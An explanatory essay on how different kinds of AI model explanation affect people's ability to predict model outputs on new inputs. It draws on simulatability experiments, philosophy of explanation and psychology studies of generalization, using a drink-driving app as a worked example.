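# Which kinds of model explanation help people predict how an AI model will behave on new inputs

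## What it means for an explanation to help prediction

An explanation of an AI model's decision is an account of why the model produced a certain output from a certain input. People want explanations for different reasons. A rejected loan applicant hopes to learn what to change, and a regulator may be looking for discrimination. An overseer, meaning a person who must judge, approve or correct what a model does, also needs to predict what the model will do next time. Testing alone is not enough for this because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim observed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail at a complex task. A language model, for example, accepts any text as input. The overseer therefore watches the model on some cases, perhaps reads explanations of them, and forms expectations about the rest.

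It takes experiments to find out whether explanations make those expectations more accurate, and which kinds do it best. This is harder than it looks, partly because researchers use the main terms in different senses.

### One decision, several explanations

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed volunteers a simulated app that decides whether people are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app based its decisions on a person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether their stomach was full or empty. John weighs 75 kg and has drunk 7 units in one hour, and the app puts him over the limit. Why did it make that decision?

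One answer is "because he drank 7 units". This is a causal explanation in its plainest form, a because-statement, which credits the output to a feature of the input. Another is "had he drunk 5, he would have been under", a counterfactual explanation, which pairs a change in the input with a change in the output. "More than 6 units means over" is a rule-based explanation: an if-then condition under which the model gives a certain output. Or one can write down what the app computes:

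blood alcohol = A / (r × W) − β × T

Here A is the alcohol drunk, in grams, and W is the body weight in kilograms. The factor r accounts for how much of the body the alcohol spreads through (about 0.68 for men, 0.55 for women), β is the rate at which the body clears it (about 0.15 grams per litre of blood per hour), and T is the time in hours since drinking began. The app outputs "over" when the result exceeds 0.8 grams per litre (0.08 percent). With British units of 8 grams, John's result is roughly 0.95. Widmark and Tandberg introduced the equation in 1924, according to *Review of Ethanol Intoxication Sensing Technologies and Techniques*. This simplest version leaves out the stomach. As an answer to the question about John, the equation is a mechanistic explanation, meaning a causal explanation that describes the process inside the model and not only the input feature that mattered.

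Counterfactual explanations are a type of contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this output and not that one?" According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, people's why-questions always have this form, even when they don't state the alternative. The survey uses "foil" for the outcome the questioner expected and "counterfactual" for the imagined situation in which the cause was absent. In John's case, the foil is "under the limit" and the counterfactual is an evening with fewer drinks. A contrastive answer could also be a rule, but the "had he drunk 5" form is the most common.

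Two other kinds of explanation are common in research on larger models. A feature attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In John's case, the units would get a large score towards "over", and his weight perhaps a small one the other way. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave its answer. A chatbot will give one on request, but the drink-driving app can't.

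The literature applies the word "causal" to three of the four answers about John. Warren and colleagues use it for the because-statement. They also note that causal explanations in AI research often take the form of if-then rules, as they did in the early medical expert system MYCIN. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use the word more strictly. A definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, restated in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), requires a continuous step-by-step chain from cause to result and contrasts this with statistical correlations and general laws, so the rule about 6 units would not qualify. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on the history of the term "mechanistic", traces it to causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn causes into effects. The equation fits that description, while "because he drank 7 units" falls far short of it.

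Much of the disagreement between studies starts with differences in the explanations participants read. Warren and colleagues found that participants gave causal explanations low ratings for satisfaction and trust, which conflicted with earlier results with causal rules. They suggested a likely reason. Each of their "because" statements covered a single case, while a general rule describes how the features and the outcome depend on each other across cases. When studies disagree about whether causal explanations help, the first thing to check is what kind of explanation each study used.

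### Simulatability and its tests

Researchers use simulatability to measure how much an explanation helps prediction. Simulatability is how well a predictor can say what the target model will output on a given input. The target model is the one being explained, and the predictor is the person or other model making the forecast. Simulatability once had a narrower meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. John's app meets that definition, because a person could do its calculations on a pocket calculator. Lipton argued that very large linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees do not, despite their reputation for clarity. Under the newer definition, the predictor can arrive at the forecast by any method, and only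 its accuracy matters.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the two tests that most of this research is based on. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the model's output and must say how to change the input to get a different output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed both tests. In the forward test, an explanation of the input being tested often gives the answer away. For example, LIME, a popular feature-attribution method, includes the model's predicted probability. They therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. For the counterfactual test, they edited the inputs themselves and asked people what the model would output on the edited version, because such answers are far easier to score than people's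 own edits. Later studies have mostly kept this form, and "counterfactual simulation" now usually refers to it. With the app, a forward question would be whether Mary, who weighs 60 kg and drank 3 units over two hours, comes out over or under. A counterfactual question would be about John again, with the same weight and the same hour but 6 units.

Counterfactual explanations are easily confused with counterfactual simulation because the terms are similar. A counterfactual explanation is something the predictor reads, while counterfactual simulation is a kind of test question that experimenters can use to test any sort of explanation, including because-statements and rules.

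### Why accuracy needs a baseline

A predictor's accuracy with an explanation is, by itself, weak evidence that the explanation helped. Someone who has never heard of the app but knows something about drinking would classify many cases the same way the app does. And if a model is usually right, a predictor can score well by solving the task and ignoring the model.

Hase and Bansal balanced the test items between cases the model had got right and cases it had got wrong, so that someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50 percent. They also measured people's accuracy twice, first after showing them examples without explanations and then after adding explanations to the same examples. The participants were undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics. Before seeing any explanations, they correctly predicted about 63 percent of the model's outputs on film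 reviews and about 71 percent on income records.

When the predictor is a language model, the baseline can be higher still. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model predictors only a task description and the class names, without examples, outputs from the target model or explanations. On several datasets the predictors scored above 0.7. The test items were again half successes and half errors of the target model, so a predictor that always gave the true label would match only the successes and score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it must also reproduce at least 40 percent of the target model's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), presumably because similar cases mislead both models. Without this baseline, a score of 0.72 with explanations would have looked like evidence that the explanations helped.

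The quantity of interest is therefore a difference:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09, or 9 percentage points. A positive gain means the explanation helped, a gain of zero means it made no difference, and a negative gain means it misled.

The plain gain has a weakness, which is that predictors who start high have little room to improve. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same self-explanations to a weaker and a stronger language-model predictor. The weaker one gained about 30 points on average and the stronger one about 15, largely because the stronger one already predicted well unaided. One remedy, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues introduced in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is to divide by the largest improvement still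 possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example this is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30 percent of the predictor's errors. If the error rate without the explanation had been 0.50, the same 9-point drop would have removed only 18 percent.

Normalized gain is sensitive to noise when the baseline is close to 1, because the denominator is tiny. At a baseline of 0.95, a one-point change in the accuracy with explanations moves the normalized gain by 0.20. The scale is also asymmetric, with a maximum of 1 but a score of −2 for a fall from 0.90 to 0.70. Both measures are averages, so a respectable gain can include cases in which the explanation turned a correct forecast into a wrong one. An overseer of a medical model would care about those cases separately from the average.

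### How new is a new input?

A claim that explanations help people predict a model's behavior on new inputs can mean very different things, depending on how similar the new inputs are to the old ones.

The new inputs closest to the examples an overseer has seen are small edits, such as John with 6 units instead of 7. Mayne and colleagues test this kind, pairing inputs that differ in at most two features. Next are new cases from the same population as the examples, such as Mary, whom the overseer has never seen. Most machine learning evaluation uses cases like these because, as Lipton describes, researchers typically split one collection at random into training and test sets. The furthest are out-of-distribution inputs, which arise under distribution shift, a systematic difference between the inputs an overseer or a model has seen and those it now meets. For example, an overseer might have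 learned how the app behaves from people who drank for an hour after work, and then have to approve its use at weddings that last all day.

Lipton retells a medical example of shift from Caruana and colleagues. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. This was accurate in the hospital data because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital then used the model to decide who needs treatment, asthma patients would receive less of it and the pattern would no longer hold. The model's outputs would then be wrong, but just as easy to predict. An overseer who knew that asthma lowered the risk score could have predicted those outputs and anticipated the error, which is what one would want an explanation to make possible.

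Tests with the same name can differ in how far the new question is from the original. In Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations, one type of edit turns "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, another 2026 paper by Hong and Roth, the "counterfactual" is a different question about the same Wikipedia passage, picked at random. Distant questions also require knowledge that no explanation of the original answer could contain. Mayne and colleagues cite a case in which a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing 2 grams with 1. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know what the model believes about dollar bills, so a wrong prediction is poor evidence against the explanation.

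None of the experiments mentioned so far were designed to test the furthest distance, so an overseer who relies on their results under distribution shift is extrapolating.

### Faithful, plausible or useful

Gain measures how useful an explanation is for prediction. This is easily confused with faithfulness and plausibility, two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg separated in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg considered a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

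Plausibility is the property closest to the feeling of understanding, but it is a poor guide to usefulness. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in counterfactual simulation. Fluency also matters less than one might expect. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence raised a language-model predictor's exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was about 2 points.

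Faithfulness and usefulness are also separate properties. The complete list of a large network's parameters is perfectly faithful, but no person could predict anything from it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. It highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The highlights help people judge whether an output is correct, which is not quite the same as predicting it, but an explanation that helps people predict outputs could likewise be unfaithful.

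Nobody can check faithfulness directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models. Mayne and colleagues use prediction as the proxy, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against inferring faithfulness from how well users perform. Their punctuation example shows that better performance doesn't prove faithfulness, but it has less force against a forward test, in which the predictor sees no explanation of the case being predicted and so has no highlighted commas to go by. They also thought strict faithfulness was unattainable and wanted researchers to measure it by degrees, so a gain in prediction could still count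 as partial evidence.

The difference between a faithful explanation and one that helps through a lucky correlation matters most to the overseer under distribution shift. Only a faithful explanation gives some reason to expect good forecasts on unfamiliar inputs, as long as the model still works the same way there. A high gain on small edits would not show which kind of explanation the overseer had.

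## What philosophical theories of explanation imply about prediction

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether a good explanation must allow its listener to predict anything. Their examples come from physics, medicine and the weather, but their theories specify what an explanation has to contain, so we can work out which new cases a listener could predict. The example of John and the drink-driving app is simple enough for us to do this with exact numbers.

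### Explanation as derivation from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument. The premises are general laws and statements about the particular circumstances, and the conclusion describes the event being explained. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the laws must be necessary for the derivation, and the premises must be testable and true. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room in the tube. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knew the relevant laws and circumstances in advance could have predicted the drop.

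Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether the event is already known. Philosophers later called this the symmetry thesis. On this view, an explanation is fully adequate only if someone could have used it beforehand to predict the event.

The app's formula meets the standard. With the formula as the law, and John's 56 grams of alcohol, 75 kg and one hour as the circumstances, the result is

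56 / (0.68 × 75) − 0.15 × 1 = 0.95 grams per litre

This is above the limit of 0.8, so the output is "over". A listener could use the same formula to work out the output for anyone else whose details they had.

"Because he drank 7 units" does not meet it. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a similar statement, that a car overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. The statement contains no law and omits most of the relevant conditions, so nobody could have predicted the accident from it alone. They accept that some statements omit only what is obvious, such as the statement that a lump of sugar disappeared "because" someone put it in hot tea. How much a listener can predict from a because-statement therefore depends on what they can add to it. Most adults know that alcohol builds up and that a large person can drink more than a small one, so they could fill in part of the law behind John's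 result. They could add much less if the model judged the safety of chemical compounds, for example, or used familiar features in a way no person would.

The rule "more than 6 units means over" looks like a law, and John's result follows from it. But it is false as a statement about everybody. For a man of 110 kg who drank the same 7 units in the same hour, the formula gives

56 / (0.68 × 110) − 0.15 × 1 = 0.60

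and the app puts him under. A listener who carried either the rule or the because-statement over to the heavier man would get him wrong. One could repair the rule by restricting it to men of 75 kg who have been drinking for an hour. It would then be true, and John's result would follow from it as strictly as from the formula. By Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements the restricted rule seems to explain John's result just as well as the formula does, although it is of no use for anyone of a different weight. Their theory guarantees that an explanation could have predicted the case it explains. It has much less to offer about the next case, which is the one an overseer cares about.

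### The barometer, the flagpole and paresis

Most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s, according to the history in Douglas (2009), *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. Some objections concerned whole sciences, such as Scriven's 1959 argument that evolutionary biology explains without predicting. The objections most relevant here are small examples.

One can predict something without explaining it. A falling barometer lets one deduce that rain is likely, and the deduction has the required form, but the barometer is a very poor explanation of the rain. Likewise, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall.

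Paresis shows that we can sometimes explain an outcome that we could not have predicted from the same facts. It is a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain, and only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop it. If a patient has paresis, their untreated syphilis explains it. But a doctor who had known only about the infection should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis.

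Both kinds of case can also arise when someone oversees a model. Suppose an overseer notices that the app classifies nearly everyone who takes a taxi home as over the limit. The app has no information about taxis, and the pattern holds only because people who have drunk a lot leave their cars behind. An overseer who relied on this pattern would predict the app's results well on ordinary evenings but badly on the night of a rail strike, when sober people take taxis too. Checking the predictions on ordinary evenings would not reveal this problem.

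The explanation of Smith's paresis still supports a useful prediction, that people without syphilis won't get paresis, even though his syphilis isn't enough to predict confidently that he will. Similarly, suppose an overseer learns that a model makes a certain error only on inputs that contain a date, and seldom even then. The overseer couldn't tell which dated inputs will cause the error, but could stop worrying about it on inputs without dates.

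### Causes as things one could change

James Woodward dealt with cases like the barometer by defining causes in terms of what would happen if something changed them. According to the review of his book *Making Things Happen* (2003) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his theory is that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change the value of Y. An intervention is an idealized manipulation that can affect Y only through X. Moving the barometer's needle by hand would not bring rain, and putting a sober man in a taxi would not change the app's output, but entering a different number of drinks could. The reviewer objected that "intervention" is itself a causal notion, which makes the definition circular if Woodward meant it to give the meaning of causal claims. The objection is weaker if the theory is a guide to testing such claims, which is mostly what an overseer needs it for.

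On Woodward's account, a good causal explanation shows how the outcome depends on its causes, so that a listener can answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", such as what the app would have output if John had drunk 6 units. That is also a counterfactual simulation question, so Woodward's theory implies fairly directly that a good causal explanation contains the information needed to answer at least some of the questions in the experiments. Experimenters can also check the answer by running the app again with 6 units, whereas doctors can't observe what would have happened to Smith without syphilis.

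Explanations of this sort don't need laws. In an example Woodward takes from Scriven, an ink bottle fell because somebody's knee hit the table. That seems a good explanation, although nobody could state an exceptionless law about knees and ink bottles. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses invariance in place of laws. A generalization is invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, and an invariant generalization can have exceptions.

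### How far a generalization holds

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, used these degrees to rank explanations by depth. One generalization gives a deeper explanation than another if it holds under a wider range of interventions, and so can be used to answer more what-if questions. Their example is an equation that predicts a plant's height from the total water and fertilizer it receives. The equation explains something, but it fails if the plant gets much of the season's water on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology should hold under more changes of this kind.

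Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways for one generalization to be more invariant than another. Perhaps the most fundamental, in their view, is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of free fall relates how far an object falls to how long it takes, but only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also work on Mars.

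In the rule about 6 units, John's weight is a background condition, like the mass of the Earth in Galileo's law. The rule holds for men who have been drinking for an hour as long as they weigh less than about 87 kg, because above that weight 7 units no longer puts a man over the limit. The rule also depends on how long a man has been drinking. If John had started three hours ago, his 7 units would come to 0.65, which is under the limit. The formula includes weight, sex and time as variables, so it still holds when they change.

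The because-statement and the counterfactual rank lower. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that a reader can use a bare causal claim to answer only one what-if question, which is what would have happened without the cause. "Because he drank 7 units" implies that some other amount would have changed the output, but not which amount. "Had he drunk 5, he would have been under" gives one such amount.

Hitchcock and Woodward argue that an explanation's depth depends on how it handles changes to the system being explained, not on how many other systems it covers. An account of a neural circuit found in a single species of snail can be as deep as an account of one found in animals from snails to humans. By the same reasoning, an explanation of the app is no worse for being false of every other app. The distinction between changing a case and finding another case matters for plants and people, but it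 doesn't matter for a model like this one. John at 110 kg and a different man of 110 kg who drank the same are the same input, so they must get the same output. An explanation that holds under changes to John's details will therefore also help with forward simulation on new people.

Even the formula works only for a limited range of inputs. Suppose the programmers made the app treat anyone above 100 kg as weighing exactly 100 kg. For a man of 140 kg who drank 10 units in an hour, the formula gives 80 / (0.68 × 140) − 0.15 = 0.69, which is under the limit. The app calculates 80 / (0.68 × 100) − 0.15 = 1.03, which is over the limit.

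| Man, after one hour | "More than 6 units means over" | Formula | App with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 kg, 7 units | over | 0.95, over | 0.95, over |
| 110 kg, 7 units | over | 0.60, under | 0.67, under |
| 140 kg, 10 units | over | 0.69, under | 1.03, over |

The mechanistic explanation fails for the heaviest man because it omits a change in the mechanism at 100 kg. The crude rule happens to get him right, so a single correct forecast is poor evidence for the explanation behind it. The 110 kg man's score differs slightly from the formula's, but an overseer who sees only "over" or "under" would count him as another success for the formula. For the 140 kg man, the formula and the app give different answers only at 9, 10 or 11 units. An overseer who knew about the cap could add it to the formula and predict everyone correctly again, but no test on people below 100 kg would have revealed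 the cap. Researchers who look for causal variables inside language models have the same problem, since they can check their findings only on the inputs they try.

Deeper explanations can also be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that in biology and the social sciences, low-level generalizations drawn straight from data are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. An overseer might likewise predict a model's behavior on familiar inputs better with a shallow rule fitted to those inputs than with a rough account of the mechanism.

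### Why this rather than that

Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that one has to understand the question before judging the answer. Part of the question is a contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant may blame on the drought and a World Health Organization official may blame on the government for not storing enough food. The drought explains why the famine happened that year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why it happened in India and not in other countries.

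Under Peter Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the contrasting case. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, provided Jones did not have syphilis too. An invitation from Monash University explains why somebody went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford sent no invitation. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Lipton argues that one can give a cause without giving a law, so ordinary explanations need not meet Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements. Such explanations also don't guarantee that the event could have been predicted, because Smith's syphilis accounts for the difference between him and Jones without making his paresis likely.

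Philosophers still disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes one view that all are, another that none genuinely is, and a compatibilist view that the dispute is merely linguistic. For prediction, what a listener learns from a particular contrast matters more than this dispute.

The app has only two outputs, so "why over rather than under?" adds little to "why over?". Naming the alternative would narrow the question much more for a model that chooses among a thousand labels. But the choice of comparison case matters even for the app. A listener who sees John compared with the 110 kg man who drank the same amount learns that weight can change the output. If John is instead compared with a man of his own weight who drank 5 units, the listener learns about the effect of drinks but nothing about weight.

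Lipton acknowledged the difficulty that real cases seldom differ in only one respect. For example, John differs in both weight and drinks from a man of 110 kg who drank 5 units. Either difference alone would have put John under the limit, since he would score 0.60 with the other man's weight and 0.63 with the other man's drinks. An explanation that cites only the drinks would be true, but the listener would not learn that the difference in weight would also have been enough.

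Counterfactual explanations of a model avoid this difficulty when they change a single feature. Lipton wrote that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, and that we turn to someone like Jones because we can't observe Smith's alternative life. With a model, we can come close to this ideal by editing the input. The resulting explanation is precise but narrow. "Had he drunk 5, he would have been under" gives one new output. A listener who also assumes that drinking less never raises the score can predict the output for John at any smaller amount, but not at 6 units, and not for other people. For example, a woman of John's weight who drank 5 units in an hour scores 40 / (0.55 × 75) − 0.15 = 0.82 and is over.

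### Invariant and useful

Douglas wanted to bring prediction back as a test of explanations without reviving the symmetry thesis. In her account, a scientific explanation must help people think of further predictions that they can check, but it need not have been able to predict the event it explains. For example, someone who learns that low pressure causes rain will forecast rain whenever the pressure drops, find that this sometimes fails, and discover that temperature and moisture matter too. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails the test because it leads to no predictions that anyone can check. Hase and Bansal's forward test, in which people see explanations for one set of examples and are tested on another, is closer to Douglas's standard than to Hempel and Oppenheim's. Douglas also cites Trout's argument that the sense of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation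 is accurate, because it can come from hindsight and overconfidence.

She also argues that people need explanations because their minds are finite and the world is too complicated to handle fact by fact, a point the theories of depth leave out. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict everything from the complete facts and might have no use for explanations. An explanation can therefore be true and highly invariant and still not help the person who receives it.

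Ranking explanations by invariance may favor ones that people can't use. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that on the 2003 versions of the theory, high-level explanations never seem to rank above fine-grained physical ones. For a neural network, the best explanation by this ranking would presumably be the full list of parameters and operations, which no overseer could use. Imbert (2013) objects that making an explanation deeper in Woodward's sense may require adding irrelevant facts, which would burden a reader further. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, considers the possibility that true generalizations in the high-level sciences are so long and convoluted that researchers could hardly formulate them. Overseers would struggle to apply such generalizations.

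Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the formula is right about every input, but people who work it out in their heads get the correct answer only 75 percent of the time. Suppose also that everyone applies the rule about 6 units without mistakes, and that the rule matches the app on 85 percent of familiar cases but only 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. People would then predict familiar cases better with the rule, by 85 percent to 75. If their arithmetic was no worse on unfamiliar cases, they would predict those better with the formula, by 75 percent to 60. An experiment that used only familiar cases would therefore favour the rule, which is the wrong explanation for an overseer who expects distribution shift.

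An explanation can often fall between the original rule and the full formula. Setting the formula equal to the limit for a man who has been drinking for an hour gives A = 0.95 × 0.68 × W, which is about one unit for every 12.4 kg of body weight. "A man is over after an hour if he drank more than one unit per 12 kg" is still an if-then rule, and most people could apply it. It gives the right answer for both John and the 110 kg man. It can be wrong near the limit, for example for a 110 kg man who drank 9 units, and it would miss the cap. But it holds over a much wider range of weights than the original rule because it takes weight into account. Which variables the explanation covers and whether a person can use it matter more here than whether it is a rule or a causal statement.

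### What the experiments can test

If the theories of invariance are right about people as well as about explanations, the because-statement, the rule and the formula should help about equally when only the number of drinks changes, and by a lot. The formula should help more than the other two when weight or time changes too. A study that varies only the feature named in the explanation would miss this difference. Because-statements should help most in fields people already know, where people can supply the rest of the law themselves. They should mislead people when the model departs from common sense.

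Contrastive explanations should help with questions about the feature that differs between the two cases, especially near the point where the output changes. Lipton's theory gives no reason to expect much benefit for other features, unless the explainer offers several contrasts that cover them.

Mechanistic explanations should work better than other kinds on unfamiliar inputs, provided that people can apply them and that the mechanism stays the same there. On familiar inputs, a simple rule may well work better. If experiments find no advantage for mechanistic explanations even on unfamiliar inputs, experimenters could give some participants a calculator that applies the explanation's formula for them, to find out why. If those participants predict well and the others don't, the explanation was sound but too hard to use.

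None of these theories determines how broadly people will apply an explanation. A listener might treat "because he drank 7 units" as a fact about John alone or as a rule for everyone. Psychologists have studied how people judge whether a causal relationship will hold in new circumstances.

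## Psychology experiments on how explanations shape generalization

Psychologists usually study generalization with invented robots, plants and vehicles, so that participants have no prior beliefs about them. In some of these tasks, participants see labelled examples, look for whatever determines the labels and then classify new examples, much as an overseer might learn to predict a classifier. But the experimenters assign the labels by a simple scheme, which may be far more regular than a trained model's behavior. In several of the experiments, participants also have to produce explanations themselves, while an overseer is often given them.

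### Explaining as a search for a rule

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 people eight alien robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape gave the right label for six of the eight robots. Feet gave the right label for all eight, because every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat ones. This rule was harder to see because the exact shape of the feet differed from robot to robot. Each robot appeared on screen for 50 seconds. Half the participants typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and the others typed a description of it.

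Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers reported the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. Explaining did not make people more likely to find a rule at all. One of the two rules was reported by 40 explainers and 46 describers, but most of those describers reported the one about body shape. Describers also mentioned feet more often than explainers did, so greater attention to feet can't account for the difference. Describers tended to name the particular shape, such as a triangle, while explainers more often used general words like "pointy".

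Explainers were also more accurate on robots with foot shapes that participants had not seen during the study phase. This was a mild out-of-distribution test, because remembering the original feet did not help.

Describing the robots may simply have made the rule harder to find. To check, Williams and Lombrozo ran a version with 240 people in which the comparison group thought aloud, and everyone knew a classification test was coming. Of the 120 explainers, 48 found the foot rule, compared with 16 of the 120 people who thought aloud. In an online version, 17 of 60 explainers found it, compared with 8 of 60 people who studied the robots however they liked. Explaining clearly helped, although most explainers still missed the rule.

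Williams and Lombrozo's account of this draws on the philosophical idea that a good explanation shows how a case fits a general pattern. On their account, people who try to explain something look for a pattern that covers as many cases as possible. In the experiment with 240 people, each participant either explained or thought aloud about only two robots. For half the participants, these were the two robots that broke the body-shape pattern. Of the 60 people who explained these two, 26 found the foot rule, compared with 8 of the 60 who thought aloud about them. Noticing an exception was seldom enough to find the rule, since 16 of the 25 people in this think-aloud group whose answers were recorded had noticed that the body-shape pattern had exceptions. An overseer who keeps a list of a model's surprising outputs might likewise learn more by trying to explain them, although real models have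 many more features than these robots.

### Patterns with exceptions

Searching for broad patterns can also do harm. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, asked 240 people to sort ten vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour and a feature that suited it to a cold or a warm climate, such as heavy insulation. For half the participants, climate separated the categories perfectly. For the others, the researchers swapped the climate features of two vehicles in every round, so the pattern was wrong for two of the ten and only the colours were fully reliable. Participants classified each vehicle, saw the right answer and then either explained it or thought aloud. They repeated the set until they made no mistakes or had completed 15 rounds.

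When the pattern had exceptions, 52 percent of the explainers never managed a perfect round, compared with 25 percent of the people who thought aloud. When it had no exceptions, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In both cases, explaining shifted people's learning towards the climate features and away from the colours.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten fictional individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted who gave, but in one version each pattern had two exceptions. One group explained the behavior as they learned, and the comparison group expected to explain it later, so both had reason to think it could be explained. When there were exceptions, the group that explained while learning made more errors, especially about the exceptional individuals. They still made more errors in the fifth and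 final round, after seeing the correct answer for each individual four times.

How much this matters depends on what an overseer has to predict. People in the vehicle experiment were rewarded for getting ten familiar vehicles right, which they could do by memorizing colours. Those memorized colours wouldn't help with a vehicle of an eleventh colour, but someone who went by climate would be right about 80 percent of the time if the pattern continued. A habit that impairs learning about familiar cases could therefore improve predictions about new ones. Williams and colleagues similarly note that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy.

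Exceptions in a model's behavior can be systematic, however. The 100 kg cap in the drink-driving app affects the same people every time. An overseer who had worked out a satisfying formula might dismiss its first few wrong forecasts about heavy people, as the explainers seem to have done with the charity donors. Williams and colleagues also describe a study by Kuhn and Katz, in which students who had explained causal claims were more likely to justify later claims with possible mechanisms and ignore evidence about which things occurred together. An overseer would make the equivalent mistake by trusting a plausible story about a model over a table of its outputs.

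People also use what they already know to decide how far a pattern extends, and Williams and Lombrozo (2013) found evidence that explaining encourages this.

Applying these results to overseers also calls for caution because learning categories may differ from learning to predict outcomes. *Is Generalization General?* compared the two with the same stimuli and test format. People generalized differently in the two tasks, which the paper attributed to their knowledge of each kind of task. Even for categories, theories differ on whether seeing more examples should make people extend a category more widely or more narrowly. An overseer could think of "over the limit" as a category of people or as an outcome to predict, so it isn't obvious which set of results would apply.

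### Which new cases an explanation brings in

An experiment by Rehder, which Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) summarize in *Explanation and inference*, suggests that a listener would treat "because he drank 7 units" as something more general than a fact about John. Participants learned about an imaginary species, the kehoe ant, which can't move in cold weather. Those who read that thick blood causes the immobility expected other ants with thick blood to be immobile too, almost regardless of how similar those ants were to kehoe ants in other respects. People who generalized from the app's because-statement in the same way would be wrong about the 110 kg man.

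In Rehder's experiment, the people who read the explanation knew a causal fact that the others didn't. Lombrozo and Gwynne wanted to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the facts in it, so they gave everyone the same facts. For example, participants read that the XP2 gene gives a plant called the narp its speckles, and that the speckles attract butterflies, which help with pollination. The text then singled out one of these facts as the reason for the speckles. In the mechanistic version, narps have speckles because of the XP2 gene, and in the functional version, they have them to attract butterflies.

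The 484 participants next considered two other speckled plants. One had the same gene as the narp, but its speckles served as camouflage. The other had a different gene, but its speckles also attracted butterflies. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely each plant was to have dense speckles if the narp's speckles were dense. Across all the plants, animals and artifacts in the experiment, the average rating for items with a shared function was 6.07 after functional explanations and 5.69 after mechanistic ones. For items with a shared mechanism, the type of explanation made no detectable difference (5.67 after mechanistic explanations and 5.57 after functional ones). An earlier experiment, in which 252 people wrote their own explanations, showed the same asymmetry.

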